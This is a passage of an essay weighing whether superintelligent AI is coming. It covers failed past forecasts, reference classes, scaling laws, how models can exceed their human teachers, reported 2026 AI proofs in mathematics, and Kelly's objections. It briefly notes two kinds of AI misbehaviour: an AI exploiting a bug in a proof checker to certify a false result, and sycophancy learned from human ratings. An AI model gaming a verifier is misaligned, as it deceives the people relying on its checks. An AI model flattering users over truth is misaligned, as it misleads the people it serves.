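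Now suppose the 15 failures amount to only three independent ones. Laplace's rule then gives 1/5, or 20%, before any other evidence, and the same tenfold evidence raises that to 71%. The prediction now looks more likely to succeed than fail, rather than the reverse, only because we counted the failures differently.

There are good reasons to count fewer than 15 failures. All of these predictions failed for the same reason, which is that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. The failures aren't independent like coin tosses, because if no such machine existed in 2000, a prediction for 1978 must have failed along with one for 2000. Forecasters also borrow from one another, as the close-knit futurists of the 1990s probably did. Muehlhauser warns that the search for predictions may have been biased, because the people who did it worked for an institute with close ties to those futurists. A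 search that began among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the past failures include more than one independent mistake. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from programs that searched and followed rules, while Moravec extrapolated from the speed of computers. These were different arguments made decades apart, and both led to dates that were too early or have yet to be borne out. Three is a reasonable number to use as an example, but there is no exact way to count independent mistakes.

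### Runs of failure that end

When an event can happen only once, every prediction of it fails until one comes true. Scott Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with a patient who takes increasing doses of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient survives all three, decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

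How much a failure should count against a forecaster depends on how confident they were. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first, and one puts the chance of disaster at each step at 2% while the other puts it at zero. After three safe steps, the first theory's probability has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%. If it had put the chance at 90%, its probability would have fallen to about 0.1%. By this standard, Simon should have lost more credibility for flatly predicting a computer chess champion within ten years than Good for judging in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before 2000. If Good meant only slightly better than even odds, he thought a miss was almost as likely as a hit, so the miss should count little against him.

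The doctor in Alexander's argument was bound to be right eventually, because every drug is toxic at some dose. Alexander thinks that AI must likewise become powerful at some level of technology, but a sceptic who doubts that superintelligence is possible will not grant this. Predictions of perpetual motion machines have also failed every time, and they always will. We therefore can't use a run of failed predictions to work out whether superintelligence is possible, since the run would look the same in either case.

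One famous run of failures, the attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, ended recently. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used this 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They thought its age hinted that a proof probably wasn't imminent. If each year since 1859 counts as a trial, Laplace's rule would have given a proof in 2026 a chance of about 0.6%. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found by working with the company's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*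 (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

This example shows why one long run of failures was a poor guide, though a single success picked out with hindsight doesn't show that such runs usually end. For most of those years, mathematicians worked without AI, so their failures were weak evidence about what a mathematician could do with it. Similarly, the failure of hand-written rules to produce general intelligence is weak evidence about systems that learn. A sceptic may fairly answer that enthusiasts always say their method is different. Simon also had impressive new programs to point to in 1957. A new method makes the old failures less relevant, but its novelty is not evidence that it will succeed.

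### Choosing a reference class

The induction also depends on the assumption that past predictions of AI are the right cases to compare with today's. Statisticians call such a set of cases a reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2035 because computers keep getting more powerful belongs to several reference classes. The base rate of success is zero for predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed, but high for predictions that computer hardware would keep improving. Armstrong and Sotala describe Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as wildly successful, and Kurzweil put AI in the same class.

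Technologies that people once thought impossible form a third reference class. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. This class is biased in AI's favor because people remember the "impossible" technologies that were built and forget those that weren't. Each side can therefore find a class that supports its view.

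Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to use reference classes more systematically to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036 from little more than the fact that decades of research had not produced it by the end of 2020. Davidson began with Laplace's rule, counting each year since 1956 as a trial, and got 20%. But the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which implies that the founders of AI should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as a trial instead raises the ten-year figure to 99%, even though nothing about the research has changed.

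Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance taken from four reference classes. In the simplest version of the model, a first-year chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failed years. The table gives the starting chances from each class and the resulting chances of AGI by 2036.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
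| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson considered the top row the most relevant, but its highest figure is more than twenty times its lowest. The row is based on a list of 11 great scientific and technical achievements that took a median of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 would put AGI in 2031, but the list leaves out projects that never succeeded, so Davidson also used more cautious figures. Measuring trials by growth in computing power instead of years raised the central estimate from 4% to 15%. After weighing the different versions, and allowing a 10% initial chance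 that AGI is impossible, Davidson settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

These figures deliberately leave out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, so they are a starting point rather than a forecast. Five more years of such evidence have come in since. They still show that the past failures matter little. With a starting chance of 1/300, the first sixteen years of AI research had about a 5.1% chance of producing AGI. After 64 years of failure, the next sixteen had a 4.2% chance. The drop is less than one percentage point because 64 years without success is unsurprising if AGI was expected to take centuries. As Davidson points out, anyone who put the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That may be a reasonable opinion, but it needs an argument about how hard the problem is,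 and the failed predictions are not evidence enough for it.

### Lessons for forecasters

The record does support a great deal of uncertainty. If one person predicts AGI for 2030 and another for 2080, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala reached the same conclusion from how widely the dates in their collection varied, and their mistake about who was an expert doesn't affect it. AI Impacts suggested in 2015 that the predictions might still be informative in aggregate, even if many were off by decades. That may be true, but averaging only helps when forecasters make different mistakes, and those who read one another tend to make the same ones.

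We also have good reason to distrust a date that rests on someone's authority or feelings. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day and can make thousands of forecasts in a career. Someone who predicts AI twenty years ahead may live to see two or three results, and until 2012 every result was that AI had not yet arrived. Armstrong and Sotala cite Good's 1962 forecast as one that rested simply on his feelings. Good was a brilliant mathematician, but mathematics gave him no practice at this kind of forecast.

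The same standard applies to sceptics, because "not this century" is also a forecast. A philosopher or an engineer who makes it on instinct has had no more feedback than Good had. Greater uncertainty doesn't always favour the sceptic either. It should lead someone who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2030 to give more weight to later dates, and someone who was sure it wouldn't arrive before 2100 to give more weight to earlier ones.

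## Can a machine that learns from human data surpass humans?

The failure of earlier predictions leaves open whether today's methods can do what older ones couldn't. Proponents argue that they can, starting from a pattern in the history of AI. The obvious objection is that language models learn from human writing, and a system that only imitates people should not surpass them.

### The bitter lesson

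Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave this pattern its name in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit computing power are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Within the few years a research project lasts, the surest way to improve a program is to build in what people already know. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a cruder program that uses far more of it then overtakes the improved one.

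One of Sutton's examples is chess, where Deep Blue won by deep search rather than by an expert's understanding of the game. Another is speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The expert systems of the 1980s and Cyc's millions of hand-written rules also fit the pattern. Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that could keep using more computation without limit.

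The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The networks that had taken over image recognition worked partly because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. Brooks was right about that, although a design that learns is still very different from a list of rules. A bigger problem for the proponents is that Sutton's lesson only compares methods with each other. Learning could beat hand-written rules every time and still level off below human ability.

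The present form of the argument tries to fill that gap:

- Methods that learn and search improve as developers give them more computation.
- The improvement from larger models and more text is regular enough to extrapolate.
- Search and reinforcement learning can then take a model beyond the people whose text it learned from.
- Developers will keep adding computation, so their systems will in time surpass people at virtually everything.

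The last step assumes that growth will continue and that skill in one field carries over to others, and both are large questions. The two steps before it are about learning itself, and there is now a good deal of evidence on both.

### What a scaling law measures

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, who published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

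L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the error added by the model's limited size and by the limited amount of text. The constants A and B scale these two terms, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

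The first row of the table describes a model the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test the formula. The second row describes a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Predicted error (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

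The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much. This halves the avoidable error. An error of 1.94 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens, and an error of 1.81 to choosing among about 6.1. By this formula, no model could get below about 5.4 tokens.

Researchers have since revised the constants, and the formula covers only the first stage of training, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It gave developers a good reason to expect that a bigger model would predict text better. But predicting text better does not necessarily make a model more capable than a person, because L measures how well the model predicts what people write, including their mistakes. For example, a perfect predictor continuing a beginner's chess game would play a beginner's move.

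For *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network to play Go using the games of human experts and another using only games it played against itself. The second network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but much better at playing, and it overtook the first within a day of training.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A chemist who reports a measurement only has to copy it from the instrument, whereas a model that predicts the number before seeing it has to work it out. Human ability is therefore not a natural ceiling on this task. But this only shows that training would reward superhuman ability if it arose. Because most sentences are ordinary, a model can also reduce its error by getting slightly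 better at predicting thousands of them.

### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

The simplest objection is that a machine that learns from humans can't surpass them. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who declines to forecast AI beyond ten years, made a more careful version of this argument in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His version applies to hard tasks, where the right decision depends heavily on context and success has no objective measure. An AI has to learn these tasks from what human decision-makers do, so Acemoglu expected it to perform about as well as the average human decision-maker.

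Even a machine that only imitates people can outperform each of them if they make different mistakes and it learns to give the majority's answer. If 11 judges each have a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 judges, that rises to about 98%. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty textbook, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many judges there are.

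Zhang, Zhu, Saphra and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models on the written moves of online games, using only games by players rated up to a set limit for each model. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next move. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, it plays like a randomly chosen player from its training data. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates its choices on the most probable move, in effect taking a majority vote among those players.

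At near-zero temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500. A player with a 500-point advantage normally scores about 95% against the weaker one, so the model was far better than any of the players it learned from. Most of the gain came from a fairly small number of positions where the choice of move mattered a great deal.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the games of players up to 1,500 were not varied enough for the errors to cancel out. A rating of 1,500 is far below a master's. Voting can only select moves that many players already favour, so it won't produce a move that everybody misses.

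A model can also gain by pooling what different people know. Few chemists are also good tax lawyers, but the same model can learn from both. Abreu, Zhang, Malach and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), distinguish this from averaging and describe another effect, in which a model combines skills to answer a question that none of its teachers could. Such breadth is already superhuman in a sense, but it doesn't make the model better at chemistry than the best chemist.

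### Search, self-play and model collapse

AlphaZero surpassed people without learning from human games. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and a network that began by playing at random. For any position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, the program used these outputs to explore 800 possible continuations, then favoured the move that did best in that search. Because it looked ahead, the search chose better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the final result of the game. The improved network made the next search better, which in turn produced better moves for training the network.

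Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaGo is a better counterexample than its successor AlphaZero, which never learned from humans. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. That result refutes the simplest form of the objection, that a machine that learns from human data cannot surpass humans, at least for board games.

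A well-known result seems to conflict with the idea that a program can teach itself. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

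Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when each model is trained on the output of the one before it. Sampling is part of the cause. If a fact appears in 1% of sentences and a model generates 100 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact, and neither can its successors. Rare knowledge is lost first, and small errors build up from one generation to the next.

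This matters because the internet is filling with text written by AI, and some sceptics took the result as a sign that models would run out of things to learn. But the result depends on throwing away the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stayed within bounds if each generation's text was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

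AlphaZero trained without human data on 44 million chess games it played against itself, and it didn't collapse. The rules of chess determined whether each game was a win, a loss or a draw, so the network trained on correct results even when it had misjudged positions. In the jackrabbit experiment, by contrast, nothing outside the model corrected its mistakes.

### Practice with an answer key

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies the same idea to language models. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 and 97 do takes about a minute. A program can therefore mark a model's attempts. The model doesn't need a human solution to learn from, and may solve the problem in a way that nobody has written down.

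The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model trained on ordinary text and trained it further by automatically marking its answers, without showing it worked solutions at this stage. On a competition for strong American school students, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking its most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%, so averaging helped here as well.

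In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubted that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts was right. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. A model with only a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The training seemed to have made the models more reliable at what they could already do, while they lost some of their rarer solutions.

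That finding was valid for the training methods of the time, but it doesn't hold for all training methods. Later the same year, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues) reported that a model trained for longer on a wider mix of problems solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried.

"Sharpening" may also matter more than the word suggests. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 consecutive correct steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10^46. If training raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, the chance becomes 37%. The original model could already produce the proof only in the sense that random typing could.

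### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems are the best available test of whether a model can go beyond its data, because the solution can't be in the training text and a proof is either right or wrong, whoever wrote it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve something like a Millennium problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

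In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that it was hard to establish whether the answers were correct without expert review. By August, OpenAI had ten results on long-standing open problems, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that finding all ten cost roughly $2,000.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. Nobody had set these problems as exercises, so that rate isn't comparable to an exam mark.

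The model worked with very little help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For many of the proofs, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean that a computer can check. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

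The most important result in the batch was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a kind of puzzle made up of many small constraints. In some of these puzzles almost all the constraints can be met, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture states that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the problems that had defeated the early planning programs. It also has consequences for many practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best solution to these problems, so programmers settle for one that is guaranteed to come close. If the conjecture is true, then for many of them, including the network problem, guaranteeing a solution even slightly closer to the best than the standard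 methods do is also NP-hard.

OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written.

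### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude had much more help with the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with it, is an accomplished number theorist, and the two went back and forth for months. By his own account, he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and found the right place to try it, and Claude then got far ahead of him. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had only been able to show that the zeros are less than 1/2 away from that line, until an earlier AI proof lowered the limit to 3/8.

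A 17-million-line proof is too long for anyone to referee by reading. Instead, a small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the ones before. The proof could still pass this check without establishing the Riemann hypothesis if the formal statement doesn't match the hypothesis, the code proves something else, or the kernel has a bug.

The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with each of these. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's standard mathematical library before Alpöge began. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof.

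Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, independently checked the proof. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six kernels accepted that version too.

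Before most of these checks were complete, Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand. The title mocks the 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots". Aaronson worried that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit a bug in Lean to prove something false. But no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

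A certificate covers only the formal proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier OpenAI result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They showed that the result's Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published beside it, so checking the Lean proof did not verify the written one. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

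The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought that people had misread it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that current AI could not have done it alone, and that AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Marcus is right that the proof doesn't show that AGI has arrived. The October results are better evidence of what AI can do without a mathematician's guidance, because most of them needed only one prompt. They include solutions to hundreds of previously open problems, though not the Riemann hypothesis. Even in the guided proof, Claude supplied something that Alpöge and everyone else in the field had lacked.

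Another complaint is that nobody understands the proof. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put this one last. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

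Mathematicians want explanations as well as verdicts, so this is a real shortcoming, but it may not last. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already unpacked the earlier proof about the distance of the zeros, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". In any case, a result that no human can follow hardly supports the claim that machines cannot surpass humans.

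### Where nobody can check the answer

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making better AI. If he is right, the methods should also work outside mathematics, because programs can be tested, chip designs can be checked against a specification, and machine learning experiments produce a score.

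Learning from tests is harder when each test is slow or can't be repeated. Rubinstein's final check of the shortened Riemann proof took five hours. A drug trial takes years, and a government can't run the same decade twice with two different economic policies. AlphaZero needed 44 million games to learn chess. At one game a day, that would have taken about 120,000 years. Better simulations and faster learning would help, but a simulation's accuracy is limited by what its builders know about the thing it simulates.

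Other questions, such as whether it was right to take a child into care or whether a novel is good, have no test, or none that everyone accepts. Developers usually train models on such questions with human ratings, which reintroduces human mistakes. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. A model that learns from such ratings gets better at giving answers its raters like, which are not always correct.

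Acemoglu's argument was about tasks like these, and it still has force here. The mathematical results don't weaken it, because success in mathematics can be measured objectively. But Acemoglu probably set the limit too low. The chess model was never told which moves were good, yet by averaging it played much better than the players it learned from. A model trained on the opinions of thousands of doctors might likewise beat the typical doctor without any data on what happened to the patients. It would still share whatever mistakes most of those doctors make.

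Model collapse also remains a danger where developers cannot separate good machine-written text from bad. They can limit it by keeping their human data, but that only preserves what people already know. The finding by Yue and colleagues has lost most of its importance in mathematics, where it no longer matters much whether training created an ability or sharpened an existing one. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can do as much for open-ended work as it has for mathematics, because the trainer has no reliable way to tell which open-ended attempts to reward.

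The report of the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

If they meant only bigger models and more text, the events of 2026 haven't proved them wrong, because developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's model spent the equivalent of hours on each problem. If "current approaches" meant everything the leading companies were doing at the time, their answer looks weaker, since that already included reinforcement learning on checkable problems. But mathematics is only one part of what AGI requires, and it is unusually easy to mark.

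Sutton has come to a similar view of human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, argued that machines are fast approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They want AI to learn mostly from the results of its own actions, with rewards based on real-world measurements, such as exam results for a system that teaches or resting heart rate for one that gives health advice. But a pupil can pass an exam without having learned much, and somebody still has to decide which measurements are worth improving.

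## Is intelligence the kind of thing that can exceed ours across the board?

The proofs of 2026 show that a machine can surpass people in mathematics. A superintelligence would have to surpass them in virtually all cognitive work, and some sceptics think no single mind could do that.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best-known version of this case on his blog in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The essay makes five claims:

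- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
- Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either.
- Reproducing human thought in another material will cost too much.
- Intelligence has limits.
- Progress takes more than intelligence.

Kelly considered superhuman AI "highly unlikely" on this evidence, but admitted he could be wrong. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly's points were all sound, because a machine can outperform us without being like us or having unlimited intelligence. Felten flatly rejected only Kelly's idea that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. If Kelly were right about that, predictions of superintelligence would be too confused to be true or false.

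### Ranking minds without a single scale

Kelly asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is very bad at most things people find easy. There is no agreed way to combine such different abilities into a single score.

Felten answers with an analogy to baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, and every major-league centre fielder does all three better than Felten, so nobody needs to decide how much throwing is worth compared with hitting to see that they are better than him overall.

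One agent dominates another on a set of tasks if it does better on every task in the set. The scores in this table are invented.

| Agent | Proving theorems | Diagnosing illness | Drafting contracts | Planning deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 55 | 80 |

A dominates B and C, so it comes first however the tasks are weighted. The order of B and C depends on the weights, because each is better at two of the tasks. A plain average puts C slightly ahead, by 62.5 to 61.25, but counting theorems twice puts B ahead, by 63 to 60. Kelly's objection is therefore sound for B and C, but not for A.

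Real models can be compared in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's newest public model, Fable 5.2, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all ten tests that both models took. Fable 5.2 also beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on six of the seven tests they shared, but did not dominate it, because Gemini scored higher on a test of business workflows (53.9% to 51.4%).

Whether one intelligence dominates another always depends on the list of tasks. Humans don't dominate squirrels if the list includes remembering where acorns are buried. This is one reason definitions of superintelligence refer to "virtually all" tasks, or tasks "of interest". A forecaster who predicts superintelligence should be able to say roughly which tasks count.

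Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The comparison is weaker for software. It would make little sense to build a crane that can also thread a needle, but a program can easily pass a sum to a calculator and a chess position to a chess engine. Felten thought that machine intelligence might always be a bundle of separate abilities, but such a bundle could still dominate us.

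### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Kelly's second claim is that a mind that does everything can't do everything well. He compares it to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none as well as a tool made for the job. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the idea by comparing mental abilities to sliders, most of which are connected, so that raising one lowers others. His evidence included savants, who are brilliant at one thing and severely impaired at others.

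*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both, argues that many of our limits come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of the brain. Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would start to fire at random. Evolution shaped the brain partly for getting along in a group, which sometimes rewards being liked more than being right. Birth doesn't limit the size of a data centre, though data centres have their own problems with power and heat.

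The same reply points out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what you would expect from Hoel's sliders. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it looks, because differences in people's total resources can hide them. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, but every household still has to choose how to spend its budget.

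The best answer to Kelly is that engineers can keep increasing a machine's budget. A phone is a compromise between dozens of functions, yet a free chess program running on one plays better than Deep Blue, which was built only to play chess. Kelly may be right that specialised machines will always beat a general one built with similar resources, but a superintelligence only has to beat people.

### The no free lunch theorem

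A mathematical result seems to support Kelly and Hoel. Suppose a light is either on or off each day, and a learner sees it for three days and then predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day patterns. A learner that predicts "the same as yesterday" is right in eight of them, and so is one that predicts "the opposite of yesterday". Any other rule is also right in eight, because each three-day history can continue in two ways and the learner can predict only one.

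The no free lunch theorem extends this to learning in general. Every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when results are averaged over all logically possible patterns, with each pattern equally likely. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists this theorem and a similar one for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. It also lists exceptions, or "free lunches", including some for coevolution, in which candidate solutions compete with one another.

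The theorem applies to brains too, so it doesn't show that humans can't be surpassed. Averaged over all possible patterns, a person predicts no better than a coin toss. People predict well because the world they live in is very regular. Lights, for example, mostly stay as they were until somebody touches the switch. A learner does well if its inductive bias, the set of assumptions it brings to its data, suits the patterns it meets. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a good model exists for any particular pattern that a computer can generate.

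A machine could therefore be better than humans at everything humans do without violating the theorem. It would have to be worse at some other task, but that task could be predicting patterns that never occur.

### Other materials and the limits of thought

Kelly's third claim concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a general-purpose computer can do any computation that another can, given unlimited memory and time. If thinking is computation, a silicon computer can in principle do what a brain does. Kelly replies that nobody has unlimited time. He argues that a machine could think like a human at human speed only if it were made of something very like human tissue, and that it would then be easier to make a human, which takes only nine months.

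Kelly could be right about copying a brain in detail. But he also expects machines to think differently from us, and calls this their chief asset. A machine that gets better results by a different method doesn't need to copy a brain.

His fourth claim is that intelligence must have a limit, as speed and temperature do, and that we might already be at it. A limit is a reasonable idea, and Genewein and colleagues also expect physical limits. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were already there, because many of the brain's constraints have nothing to do with thinking. In chess and Go, where we can measure the gap, the best human players turned out to be far from the limit.

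Even if no machine ever had a better idea than the best human could, machines could be faster and more numerous. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one like a human mind, "just faster in answering". Suppose a company had a program exactly as good as an expert researcher and ran 100,000 copies at twenty times human speed. They would do two million researcher-years of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is to outdo tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which for 50,000 experts is 500,000 researcher-years. The copies could meet that standard on problems that need only thought, if they coordinated well.

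### Arguments that machines cannot match us

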